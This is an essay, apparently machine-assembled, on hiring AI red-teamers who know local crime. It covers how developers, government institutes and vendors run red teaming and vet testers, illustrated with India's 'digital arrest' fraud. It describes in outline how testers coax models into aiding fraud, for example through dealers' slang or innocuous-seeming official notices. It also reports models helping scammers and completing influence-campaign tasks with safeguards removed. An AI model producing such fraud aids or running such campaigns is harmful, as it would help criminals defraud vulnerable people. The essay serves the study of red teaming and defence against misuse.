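# Hiring AI red-teamers who know local crime: recruitment, pay, harm and vetting

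## What the work is and who does it

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an adversary and trying to make it produce harmful or forbidden results before someone with worse motives does. Red-teamers may be employees, contractors, invited experts or volunteers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how a red-teamer takes on the role of a harasser, a trafficker or a terrorist, works out how such a person would get round the system's defences, and then judges how harmful the answers are. Developers use the results to fix the model and build tests for later versions.

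The US military coined the term "red team" during the Cold War, when some of its own forces played the enemy in exercises. Red stood for the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy. Computer security specialists adopted the term for staged break-ins, and AI companies borrowed it from them. A security red team tries to break into a system, while an AI red team more often tries to make one produce something it should not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and found that the field still had no agreed best practices (CSET 2025). It also warned against treating a red-team exercise as a guarantee. Red teaming can reveal weaknesses, but it cannot prove that none remain. The choice of testers matters because any weakness they do not think to test for stays in the product.

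External red teaming is red teaming by people outside the company that built the model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for it, including that outsiders have less of a conflict of interest and know things that staff do not. The paper lists regional politics and cultural context alongside law and medicine as fields where a developer may need help. Software can do part of the work, since one model can generate attacks and another can grade the replies. The paper also describes a mixed method in which people write a first set of attacks and software uses them to generate many more. A few good cases from someone who knows a crime can then grow into a large test, but if nobody in the first group knew the crime, the large test may well miss it too.

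### Language, culture and crime

Local criminal-domain knowledge means knowing how a kind of crime or manipulation works in a given place: its methods, slang, targets, payment routes and the institutions it exploits. It is different from speaking the language or knowing the culture, though a job advertisement for a "native speaker with local knowledge" can easily blur the three. Many people have one without the others. For example, a translator in Lisbon may write faultless Hindi but never have heard of a fraud that many pensioners in Delhi fear, and a detective may know where the stolen money goes but need an interpreter to read the messages.

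India's "digital arrest" fraud illustrates the difference. Callers pose as officials, tell victims they are under investigation, and keep them on a video call until the money is gone. In October 2026 the Hyderabad police issued a new warning after a 72-year-old woman lost 22 million rupees. According to IANS's *Hyderabad Police cautions citizens against digital arrest fraud* (2026), the caller claimed to be an officer of the Central Bureau of Investigation, India's federal investigating agency. He or she said someone had booked a parcel of drugs in the woman's name, showed her a forged warrant, and made her pay "security deposits" into several mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. The police say such gangs make a room look like a police station, order the victim to stay alone with the camera on, and invent new charges once the first payment arrives.

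Indian law has no procedure called "digital arrest". In *Digital arrest*, Ashish (2026), a serving police officer, explains that a person under real arrest may see a lawyer, that the police must inform a relative or another nominated person, and that they cannot ordinarily hold anyone beyond 24 hours without judicial authority. The fraud reverses nearly all of this. Ashish says the fraudsters isolate victims deliberately, because a frightened person who cannot consult anyone is easier to manipulate.

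Suppose a red-teamer, playing the fraudster, asks a model in Telugu, the main language of Hyderabad, for help with an official letter. The model declines to forge a warrant but writes a courteous notice asking a bank customer to keep an inquiry confidential and move some savings for verification. Does this response count as a failure?

A translator would check whether the Telugu is correct, whether it has the stiff tone of a government office, and whether the model refuses the same request in English. These checks are useful, but the notice contains no threats or obscenity, so a translator who knew only the language could reasonably pass it.

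A resident of Hyderabad would probably recognise the notice at once. The Indian government has replaced the ringing tone on phone calls with recorded warnings about cybercrime, in regional languages, seven or eight times a day, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Combating Digital Arrest, Blackmail, and Cyber Impersonation of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). A resident also knows which agencies' names frighten people, but may be unable to say how much the notice would help a gang that already has its own forged letterheads.

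A fraud investigator would look at how the same notice helps the scam. The request for confidentiality isolates the victim, and the "verification" starts the payments. The notice contains no threat, but that hardly matters because the caller makes one by voice. The investigator would also know that legal accuracy is a poor measure of how dangerous such a notice is. In September 2025, a couple of retirement age lost 10.55 million rupees to callers. The Supreme Court of India recorded in *In Re* (2025) that the callers showed them a "freeze order", an "arrest order" with the stamps of both an enforcement officer and a court, and a "surveillance order" with forged judges' signatures. The documents were all part of a procedure that does not exist. A reviewer who had read the case files would not mark a model's forged order as low-risk just because it got the law wrong.

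The investigator also knows more about how the money moves. NITI Aayog's *Digital Arrest The Modern Day Cyber Scam* (2025), from the Indian government's policy think tank, describes gangs splitting the proceeds into smaller sums, passing them through many accounts and sending them offshore. In one case the CBI traced 238 victims and 67 "first-layer" accounts, which receive victims' money first, and searched 93 places in 16 states, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams* (2026). Someone who has worked such a case might ask the model about moving money without mentioning arrest.

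The same knowledge is useful for judging answers meant to help victims. Suppose a victim, still on the call, asks a model whether the officer can really do this. A reply that tells the person to "confirm with the officer" would send the victim back to the scammer, however fluent and sympathetic it was. The national cybercrime centre's advice, reported by The Tribune, is that police, customs officers and judges do not arrest anyone by video call. The Hyderabad police add that victims should ring the agency on a number it has officially published, and that a quick report can help to freeze the money. An investigator would fault an answer that left out this advice.

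This knowledge also goes out of date. Complaints about digital arrest and related crimes rose from 39,925 in 2022 to 123,672 in 2024, according to the Home Ministry, and reported losses rose from about 0.9 billion rupees to 19.4 billion. Complaints then fell to 58,249 in 2025 and to 16,377 in the first half of 2026, according to Bar and Bench. A tester whose experience stops in 2024 therefore knows the fraud as it was when complaints peaked. Complaint counts don't show whether the gangs gave up or moved to another fraud that victims report under a different heading.

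With other crimes too, a specialist may notice what a translator or resident would miss. In weapons trafficking, a model might refuse a question that names a pistol but answer one that uses the local dealers' word for it. Even with a good dictionary, a translator could think the word meant a household object, while a customs investigator would know it meant a gun. An influence operation is a coordinated and deceptive effort to shift public opinion or behaviour, and the model output most useful to it may look mild. An example is a post about a broken well, written for a district where two communities have fought over water and an election is near. A resident might recognise that the post is inflammatory. A journalist who had traced earlier campaigns there would also ask whether the model will write forty versions in forty voices, which matters more than the wording of any one of them.

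### The scam centres

Besides police officers and reporters, the people who know these crimes best include trafficking victims who were made to commit them. In June 2026 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and "FRONTLINE", an American public television series, published an investigation of the compounds in Myanmar where criminal groups run online fraud as an industry. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), the version that ABC News carried, opens with Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a man from Kerala in southern India whom traffickers had taken to one of the compounds. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, and had four days to make each target fall in love with her. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in at least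 17 countries in a single month.

Others have stories like Koorimannil's. AP interviewed 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers, and reviewed tens of thousands of leaked files. An armed militia protects KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and the US Treasury has designated that militia a transnational criminal organisation. After Myanmar's military government began demolishing KK Park in October 2025, at least 25 new sites appeared or grew elsewhere in the country. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan looking for work to support his family, spent four months in KK Park. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), he says a recruitment agency at home promised him a customer service job in Bangkok and his captors seized him at the airport.

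The compounds already use AI. AP identified two software suites in use there, in which OpenAI's ChatGPT was the most prominent AI model and Google's Gemini also appeared. Both companies said they have robust programmes to stop scammers, and OpenAI banned three accounts because of what the reporters showed it. C4ADS (2026), a Washington security nonprofit that worked with AP, examined the source code. One tool translates between more than 100 languages and includes a chatbot that can help a scammer pass as an expert in a trade. Another sends automatic replies and lets one scammer hand a victim on to another. The software also has lawful uses, and C4ADS says only that some features "likely" serve deception or the control of trafficked workers.

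A gang with this software no longer needs people who speak the victim's language, so a red-teamer who brings only the language brings knowledge that criminals now get from a machine. Recruiters may also need more than one person to cover how the crime works. Koorimannil knew the conversation and the software, but a worker in his position would see little of the laundering, which a bank investigator might know down to the individual account.

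The AP files mostly concern romance and investment fraud, so they are not direct evidence about digital arrest. India's Home Ministry has found that cross-border syndicates often run digital arrest scams, according to the Consulate General of India, Hong Kong. When police arrested two men over a Delhi case in October 2026, the digital trail pointed to Cambodia, according to Rediff's *Police Uncover Major Digital Arrest Cyber Fraud Ring* (2026). The victim lived in Delhi and the arrested men came from Rajasthan and from Jammu and Kashmir, but part of the operation may have been abroad. People with local knowledge of such a crime can therefore be in several countries.

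### From developer to worker

AI developers often reach people who know about local crime through intermediaries. The developer decides which dangers to test for, then may pass the work to a vendor, a company that supplies testers or finished tests. The vendor finds workers, sometimes through a subcontractor or an online marketplace, and gives them tasks. The workers attack the model, record what it does, and send their findings back through the same chain.

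CSET points out that a company planning a red-teaming exercise is predicting what its model will do in the world, and these predictions determine who is on the team and what they look for. The testers may then not resemble the people who matter, whether ordinary users or skilled criminals. Using a vendor adds another chance of error. If a developer worried about fraud against Indian pensioners orders "Hindi safety testing", the vendor can meet that request in full with people who know nothing about fraud.

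Outsiders find the chain hard to inspect. Gillespie and colleagues note that labour becomes harder to trace and protect once companies divide it among workers in many countries. Zhang, Milton and colleagues add in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) that non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid workers to talk about their work, often hide red-teaming from researchers.

Testers fall into six rough groups. Staff specialists work for the developer. They usually have secure jobs and understand the model, but Gillespie and colleagues observe that they may have little training in languages, history or law, and may not be free to refuse a task or raise concerns in public. Invited experts are academics, lawyers, scientists or investigators whom the developer approaches for a particular test. They have sometimes received prestige, job opportunities or free use of the model instead of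 money.

Marketplace contractors are self-employed, and a vendor matches them to short projects, usually for an hourly rate. Mercor is one company that lists such work. Outsourced employees do similar tasks on a vendor's payroll, often in a country where wages are lower than in the developer's own. Both groups can work in the same city and test the same model.

Public participants attack models at open events or in online contests. More than 2,000 volunteers, including novices and children, did so at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* draws on visits to three public events and interviews with 26 people to examine what such exercises can add. Government evaluators work for state bodies such as the AI safety institutes. The developer does not pay their salaries, and they could, at least in principle, ask their country's police which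 frauds are currently circulating.

Most of these arrangements originated in 2022 and early 2023. OpenAI had made preliminary risk assessments for earlier models, but it dates its external red teaming to the 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The crowdworkers both attacked the chatbot and judged its replies. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI instead called on more than 50 experts from a narrow range of fields, mostly cybersecurity and "trust and safety", the departments that deal with abuse on internet platforms.

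Three views of how to run this work have since developed. One is that developers should choose testers directly, by inviting experts and opening some exercises to the public. Another favours hiring through vendors, which can assemble people in many countries faster than a developer could. The third is that fair pay, secure contracts and protection from harm have to come first, whoever does the hiring. A developer could accept parts of all three, but their supporters disagree about whether the choice of testers really determines which dangers are found, how much the work hurts testers, and whether the usual safeguards help. They also disagree about vetting, which means checking a person's identity, background and motives before giving them access, and limiting that access afterwards. Strict vetting might keep what testers learn away from criminals, but it might also exclude Koorimannil, who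 knows the business because armed men made him work in it.

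## Inviting testers directly: selected experts and public exercises

A developer that chooses its own testers can decide what to look for and who should look for it at the same time. For example, staff worried about fraud against Indian pensioners can call a fraud investigator in Hyderabad, and if she says the gangs changed their method last spring, they can rewrite the test that afternoon. A vendor hired to carry out a fixed test plan would have little reason to question the plan.

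Developers also have information that outsiders lack. Their staff have seen early results for the new model and know which abilities have improved most. They can give a tester access to a version nobody else has, and can change the model in response to what the tester finds. Supporters of public exercises accept much of this but do not want the company to choose every tester. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, discuss the criticism that in-house teams are not diverse enough and put the developer's own categories of harm ahead of those users would name.

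### How OpenAI designed its tests

In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues described how OpenAI planned a red-teaming "campaign", its word for a test limited to one model or one area of concern. OpenAI may do some of this differently now, but the account goes through the decisions in order and shows where local knowledge could be used.

Staff begin with a threat model, a reasoned list of the ways a system could do harm. They base it on early test results, past trouble with the company's content rules and the uses they expect. Ideally they attach a question to each area: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For digital arrest, the answer might be the loss of savings, to older people in India, posed by gangs who pretend to be police on video calls. An answer this specific helps staff decide whom to invite. OpenAI's sample questions are broader, such as how a model might help with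 campaign material and voter targeting, or how it might help someone obtain or distribute illegal materials. The paper presents these questions as illustrative, for red-teamers to reshape.

OpenAI's staff usually write the first list, and outside experts then narrow or widen it. A weakness of this order is that an investigator can point out a type of fraud missing from the list only if someone has already thought to invite an investigator.

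The paper lists profession, education, gender, age, location and languages as things to vary when choosing testers, and the mix depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized expertise in the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience of misinformation and bias mattered more. The testers may be individuals, academic groups or specialist firms, so a developer that invites testers directly can still hire a vendor for part of the work.

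Staff then decide which version of the model the testers will use. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but it is awkward to use and some of its faults will disappear before release. A version with some safeguards shows whether the model refuses when it should. A nearly finished version also lets testers attack the filters around the model. Only the released product has the company's full monitoring and enforcement, but by then customers have it too. The last two may be the most useful for a fraud investigator, because a gang would face the same obstacles.

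The instructions can leave testers free to explore or give them fixed topics and threat models. Some testers reach the model through an API, which lets their own software send it many requests. This suits a programmer better than a retired detective, who would probably do more with an ordinary chat window. Testers record their prompts, the model's answers, the type of harm and their rating of its severity, and may add notes explaining the rating. For local crime, these notes could matter more than the rating, because an engineer in San Francisco may not see why a polite notice in Telugu is dangerous.

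Finally, staff turn the findings into tests they can repeat. They check whether an existing rule covers each example and whether the model broke it. If no rule applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. They then use the testers' prompts as starting points for more tests. People exploring DALL-E 3 freely found gaps, including images likely to misinform. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more requests of the same kind, and used a GPT-4 classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to check whether the system refused them or safely rewrote them.

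In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI was optimistic about automated attacks but said they had typically repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. It presented a new training method to make the attacks more varied.

Ahmad and colleagues also admit that this kind of testing takes a lot of time and money, that its results go out of date as the model changes, and that as models improve, testers will need to know more to judge the answers correctly. They also raise the problem of "picking early winners", where a researcher or entrepreneur who sees a model months early may gain an unfair advantage over rivals.

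### Anthropic's outside experts

Anthropic calls its version Policy Vulnerability Testing. Its *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes how staff and outside specialists plan a test together, run it and then meet to decide what to fix. One partner was Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. The specialists began with questions an honest voter might ask, such as how to register in Cape Town, and then moved on to attacks. In the first round on election administration, they found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated answers about registration. Staff and specialists agreed on about ten remedies, including sending users to official sources more often.

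This is the best published example of a product changing because experts and developers worked in direct contact. It also shows why developers still need the experts after automating some of the work. Anthropic had a model expand the experts' questions into a set of more than 700 about European Union elections. Staff checked 64 of them and found 89% generally relevant. The company says checking such questions sometimes takes specialist knowledge, in which case it goes back to the experts or to its own trust and safety team.

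Anthropic ran more than a dozen rounds of this testing, including some before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union. The detailed results it published are mostly about whether voters get accurate information, which is easier to check than whether a post would inflame tensions in a particular district.

By April 2026, Anthropic described its tests for influence operations differently. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the company used simulated conversations that follow a manipulator's tactics step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94%. Anthropic also tested whether models could run a whole campaign without a person directing each step. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Only Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed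 more than half of the tasks when safeguards were removed.

The update names outside groups only for a review of freedom of expression, and Anthropic does not say who devised the manipulators' tactics. For Mythos Preview, *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that independent evaluators supported the company's view that the model still needed substantial human direction. But a score of 94% depends on what the test's designers recognised as manipulation. If none of them knew why a post about a broken well was dangerous, the model could write that post and still pass.

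Less is public about outside experts on fraud. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says Anthropic's partners include experts in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health, but does not mention fraud. In July 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it uses internal and external red-teamers to test for misuse such as fraud. The confirmation appeared on its Transparency Hub, a public page about its safety practices, and did not say whether the external red-teamers included fraud investigators.

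### Specialists on the payroll

A developer can also hire the expert outright. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) relayed a March 2026 BBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI were both looking for weapons specialists. The duties in Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) are mostly those of a safety engineer and policy writer, though the job title surprised people. The specialist designs tests of what the model knows, works out how someone might misuse it, reviews suspicious traffic, helps build detection software and responds quickly to dangerous requests.

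Anthropic wanted a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field, though its advertisement set the minimum education at a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. It also wanted at least five to eight years in chemical weapons or explosives defence, and knowledge of "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material. The pay was $245,000 to $285,000 a year. OpenAI offered up to $455,000 for a researcher in biological and chemical risks, according to the BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. By July the range was $295,000 to $445,000, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

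Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse of its models, on subjects from nuclear weapons to financial scams. The *Safeguards Policy Analyst, Fraud & Scams* post pays the same as the chemical weapons post. The analyst writes the rules on fraud, reviews flagged conversations, helps engineers tune the detection software, and consults outside researchers, fraud experts and people who liaise with the police. Anthropic wanted someone who already knew the common schemes, including "pig butchering", in which a fraudster wins a victim's trust over weeks and then proposes a fake investment. It preferred experience at a large technology company, a bank, a fraud intelligence firm or a police unit. Anthropic has also sought an investigator to find and disrupt influence operations that misuse its models.

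Staff have one big advantage over invited experts because they can see what real criminals ask. An analyst reviewing flagged conversations may see what a gang tried that morning, which is more current than an outside investigator's knowledge of what the gangs in her city did last year.

But permanent specialists suit some dangers better than others. A nerve agent works the same way everywhere, so one good chemist can help protect users in every country. Fraud differs between countries, as do the banks, the police and the words people use. Anthropic's fraud advertisement specifies no language or country. One analyst could hardly cover every country anyway, so the outside contacts matter a great deal.

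Weapons trafficking falls somewhere between the two. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), first published in August, calls for experience in a setting such as a military laboratory, a defence research agency or a weapons company. Applicants must understand the laws on transferring weapons, and experience with export controls is an advantage. Someone with this background would know a lot about guidance software and licences but might not know the slang smugglers use for a pistol.

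Some criticism of the hiring was about tone. Axios noted that people already accuse Anthropic of being too gloomy, and the advertisements gave them more material. A company spokesperson replied that the job titles name the exact harm because this is necessary to recruit the right people. The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* raised the more serious objection that the companies building the dangerous capability also decide how to contain it, while the United States has no comprehensive AI safety law. Anthropic answered that it regularly has experts test its models before release. That is a good reason to hire them, but it does not meet the objection, because an employee can find a serious flaw and still have no power to delay the product.

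### The British government's criminal misuse team

The UK AI Security Institute is a partial answer because its staff work for the state. It launched a criminal misuse team in February 2025 to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, according to SecurityInformed (2025). UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the institute was advertising in July for engineers and someone to lead the work.

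The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* explains how its team measures how much AI could help criminals. The team first identifies the stages of a crime at which AI could help most, for example by letting a criminal approach more victims at once. It then builds tests to measure that help, including tests with audio, video and images. Subject experts play criminals in conversation with the models, and the team uses their findings to inform the automated tests. The team also studies anonymised records of how people use AI. Serious crime specialists elsewhere in government advise on the work.

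The institute hires different people for its own staff. The requirements in the AI Security Institute's *Criminal Misuse Research Scientist* advertisement include doctoral-level research experience in computing or a related field, good programming and strong statistics. A record of research on fraud, scams or influence operations is only something the candidate would "ideally" have. The package ran from £65,000 to £145,000, and even the maximum is below the minimum of Anthropic's range for a fraud analyst.

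This division of labour seems sensible because it is easier to borrow a detective for a week than to teach one experimental design. The AI Security Institute can borrow from colleagues who see current cases, whereas a private company has no such right to call on the police. However, the specialists are British officials, so they will be most familiar with crimes that reach Britain. The institute also says it cannot publish all its methods because the work is sensitive, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it consults the right people.

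### Opening the door to everyone

Public exercises start from the idea that nobody knows in advance who will find the problem. In September and October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) piloted its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Its red-teaming partner was Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI. Kennedy and colleagues, several of them from Humane Intelligence, report that any US resident aged 18 or over could join online and that 457 people enrolled. The organisers particularly invited AI researchers, security specialists, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and policymakers. They do not mention police officers or bank investigators, although both could join.

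Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel guide state false facts and a television guide reveal the endings of programmes. NIST (2025) explains that these harmless tasks stood in for serious ones. A plot spoiler, for instance, represented any information a system should protect, including private data and dangerous knowledge. Testers could also score by making the system withhold something it should have shared. Using harmless tasks let hundreds of strangers practise attacks without learning anything a criminal could use.

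The pilot also served as the first round of selection for an in-person event. According to Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024), those who passed the online round would be invited to Arlington, Virginia, for an event held alongside the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS). Kennedy and colleagues say the organisers drew the team from the 30 highest scorers. In late October the team split into two groups and attacked systems from four companies or other owners, all used in office software. One system could generate video, and another could answer questions about a user's documents. The testers looked for failures in six categories from a NIST list of AI risks, and also judged whether the list was useful for red teaming.

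The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that around 40 people found 139 new ways to break the systems during the two-day exercise, and that the government never published the results, reportedly for political reasons. Kennedy and colleagues do not name their government partner at CAMLIS, but The Decoder identifies it as NIST.

The organisers concluded that public exercises can draw on the variety of people across a whole country, give small developers testing they could not otherwise afford, and let the public influence what developers test for. They published few figures to support this, and the 139 findings are not enough to confirm it because nobody had a team of invited experts test the same systems for comparison.

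A NIST official named Przybocki argued, in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, that human testers can reveal effects that nobody knew of beforehand. NIST's report on the pilot gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The travel application scored 0.72 on prepared questions and 2.88 when people attacked it. The television guide's score rose from 2.29 to 3.55, while the meal planner's fell from 6.30 to 3.39. The meal planner's prepared questions included requests about a nut allergy and coeliac disease, so whoever wrote them had evidently considered how a recipe could do harm. The scores combine several kinds of judgement and are not failure rates, but they suggest that a crowd of testers can find problems that prepared questions miss, and that a few well-chosen questions can sometimes reveal more risk than the crowd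 does.

The pilot also showed that answers are hard to judge. Across all its tests, reviewers made 964 judgements of risk. They decided 185 times that a system had broken its rules and 445 times that it had not, and in 111 cases they could not tell. The questions were about recipes, travel and television. Answers about fraud would be harder to judge, and a larger crowd of testers would add to the reviewers' work without making it easier.

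### Microsoft's alliance

In July 2026 Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance to reach more people without opening its testing to everyone. Through the alliance, according to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company has given unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents. It is also building a network of specialists who will join its red team for particular tests, including regional experts who know a language, a culture or a type of attack that its own staff may not.

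Microsoft's stated reason is that many of the most serious failures require expertise or regional understanding "that no single internal team can fully replicate on its own", which is close to the central argument for local knowledge. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, whom Microsoft quotes, hopes such partnerships will bring more attention to local risks.

The sums look modest. Emily Tseng's laboratory at the University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). If the other 17 received the same, the total would be $450,000, less than two of Anthropic's fraud analysts earn in a year. The gifts are unconditional, so the laboratories can stay independent, but Microsoft can't require any of them to study fraud. The research Microsoft describes is mainly about cybersecurity.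 The specialist network looks more promising for local crime, although Microsoft has described the specialists it wants but hasn't explained how it will choose or pay them.

### Who gets left out

Direct invitations favour people whom a developer's staff have already heard of. When a well-regarded institute is invited, its researchers become better known and get early access to models, which adds to their advantage. Requiring formal qualifications narrows the pool further. A constable who has taken statements from 200 fraud victims may have no publications, and Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who learned how fraud works as a captive in Myanmar, has never worked in a technology company's fraud department.

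Developers can fairly reply that they need people quickly, and that a doctorate or a known employer is some evidence that a stranger is competent and honest. Anthropic tells applicants not to rule themselves out because they lack a listed qualification, and OpenAI's design includes place and language among the things to vary. Both measures are well meant, but neither helps staff find the constable. Staff would have to ask police forces, victims' groups and local newspapers for names, and pay someone to follow them up.

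Open exercises can reach the constable, but they are badly suited to what she knows. An organiser who asked hundreds of strangers to extract a working fraud from a model could teach some of them how to commit it. ARIA avoided this danger by using tasks about spoilers and recipes, so it showed little about whether anyone could get help with a crime. Public contests also tend to offer prizes or bounties, so a specialist who spends a weekend testing and finds nothing may not be paid.

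The organisers' best answer is the two-stage design, in which anyone can enter a harmless first round and a few people are then invited to test real products in a closed room. The design is good, but the first round selected for the wrong skill if the purpose is to find crime specialists, because the organisers invited people who were good at tricking chatbots. A customs investigator who had never used a chatbot could have come 300th, and the closed round in Arlington would have gone ahead without her expertise. Organisers could fix this fairly easily by asking entrants about their work and reserving some second-round places for people with relevant experience.

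ARIA's residence rule is harder to work around, and it would have excluded someone who investigates fraud in Hyderabad. Kennedy and colleagues think other governments can copy the approach, and Singapore has already organised an exercise covering nine countries.

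## Hiring through vendors

A company that already has people in Hyderabad can meet a residence rule there. To recruit its own testers for a model it plans to release in Telugu, Thai and Swedish, a developer would have to advertise in several countries, judge applicants in languages its staff may not read, and pay each person legally. A vendor has often done much of this before a developer places an order. Employers take about two months on average to fill a job, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors. A vendor that has already interviewed several hundred suitable people can start inviting them at once.

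Vendors also make it easier to pay people in other countries. Mercor has contractors in more than 45 countries, collects their tax forms and pays them through Stripe or Wise, two online payment services. If a developer directly hired a retired detective to test a model for two weekends, its lawyers and payroll staff might spend more time on her contract than she spends on the testing.

Some vendors also monitor offenders for social networks, so they can see the false profiles and messages criminals use there, which a developer's own fraud analyst can't. They may notice a new method before anyone tries it on a chatbot. Johnston (2025) argues in *Why Most GenAI Red Teaming Misses the Real Threats* that the engineers who understand a model often can't predict how a real attacker would use it, and that people with both kinds of knowledge are rare and slow to train. Johnston writes marketing for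 Alice, a vendor that sells this expertise, but any developer that tried to cover thirty countries with its own staff would still soon run short of such people.

### Three kinds of business

Mercor is an expert marketplace. Its founders began in 2023 by matching Indian programmers with American start-ups over WhatsApp and Google Sheets. By October 2025 it had more than 30,000 active contractors, and India was the largest source. Mercor finds people by advertising openly and interviewing them with software. It also pays for referrals, and its *AI Safety Red Teamer* listing offers up to $340 for each successful one. Referrals could help find people who know local crime, because a fraud investigator probably knows others, including some whom no developer has heard of.

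Scale AI and Surge AI grew by selling labelled data, which consists of examples that people have sorted, rated or corrected so that a model can learn from them. They now also sell tests. Marketplaces mainly supply people, but these companies can plan the test, run it and deliver the results. Surge has a network of about a million workers. According to Sacra's *Surge Turns Vendors Into Safety Stack*, an investor summary, clients specify the skills they want and Surge sends the tasks to workers it has vetted. Scale AI advertises thousands of trained red-teamers and a separate network of experts.

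For the test in *Adversarial Robustness*, Scale AI used a much smaller team of ten full-time red-teamers, who worked together in one place and wrote 1,000 prompts. Each had passed three rounds of interviews, which included take-home quizzes and live attempts to get harmful answers from open-source models. Scale chose them for creativity and variety of outlook. The backgrounds it lists include chemistry, medical research, English literature, music education and running a small business, but not policing or fraud investigation.

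Those choices suited the test, which covered harms that almost everyone recognises, but the test was a poor fit for local crime. Scale defined illegal activity by US federal law. It classed writing a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into giving up information or money, as a lesser harm, and the ranking of models counted only the most serious harms. A model that wrote a polite, fraudulent notice in Telugu might therefore not have dropped in the ranking at all.

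Alice, called ActiveFence until January 2026, is a threat-intelligence company that studies offenders and sells what it learns. It began by helping online platforms find abusive content. It relies more on its own researchers than on open advertisements. It calls its store of offenders' tactics the "Rabbit Hole", and its *AI Security Reference* claims coverage of more than 120 "languages and cultural contexts".

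It is unclear from that number how many of the 120 have someone who knows the local frauds. Johnston describes the store as a decade of attack patterns used against live AI systems, but for much of that decade the company was mainly protecting social platforms. Its records are probably strongest on crimes that leave public posts. Digital arrest happens largely on phone and video calls, so a company that watches platforms may see very little of it.

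### Which developers are clients

Vendors are more willing than their customers to disclose that they work together. Among customers, Amazon is the clearest exception. It says in its technical report on the Nova 2 models that it engaged outside specialists, including ActiveFence and Innodata, another data company, to evaluate "critical areas" in which they had expertise. Amazon also confirms that it uses third parties for red teaming in a disclosure on a website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

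For most other relationships, the evidence comes from the vendors or from investors' research. Alice's *The “Secret Sauce” Protecting the Internet is Now Securing AI* (2026) names TikTok, Nvidia, Cohere and Black Forest Labs as clients or partners alongside Amazon, and claims that Alice protects seven of the ten largest AI foundation models. Mercor claimed in 2025 to work with all of the top five AI laboratories. Contrary Research lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among Mercor's clients, and lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic among Surge's. Sacra says that Surge's red-teaming supports laboratories such as Anthropic.

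These client lists may well be accurate, but a developer's name on one doesn't show that it bought red teaming, let alone that anyone tested its model for fraud in India. Developers buy many services from these companies, and most have nothing to do with crime. Mercor's contractors rank a model's medical answers and write legal analyses for it to imitate, and Alice moderates content for social platforms.

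### From listing to first payment

Suppose a woman in Hyderabad who used to investigate fraud for a bank wants to do this work through Mercor. She might find Mercor's *AI Safety Specialist* listing on an Indian job board, tagged "Fresher", which means someone new to the job market. The duties are to attack conversational models in English and Telugu, classify the failures and write reports that a client can act on.

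She uploads her résumé, does an interview with an AI system and submits a form. Mercor estimates that all three steps take 20 to 30 minutes. In the interview, a synthetic voice asks about her résumé and follows up on her answers, while the software assesses her reasoning, communication and knowledge of her field. She must keep her whole face in view of the camera. Mercor's *AI Interview* guide allows up to three retakes, but hiring managers can see how many she has used.

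An interview like this can be fast and consistent, and if she passes, Mercor can reuse the result for other projects. It is less clear how well it would assess the local knowledge that makes her valuable. If she explains how a gang divides a victim's money among mule accounts, the software can assess whether the explanation is clear. But it may lack the information to check whether gangs still do it that way, since an AI interviewer can have the same gaps as the model she is applying to test.

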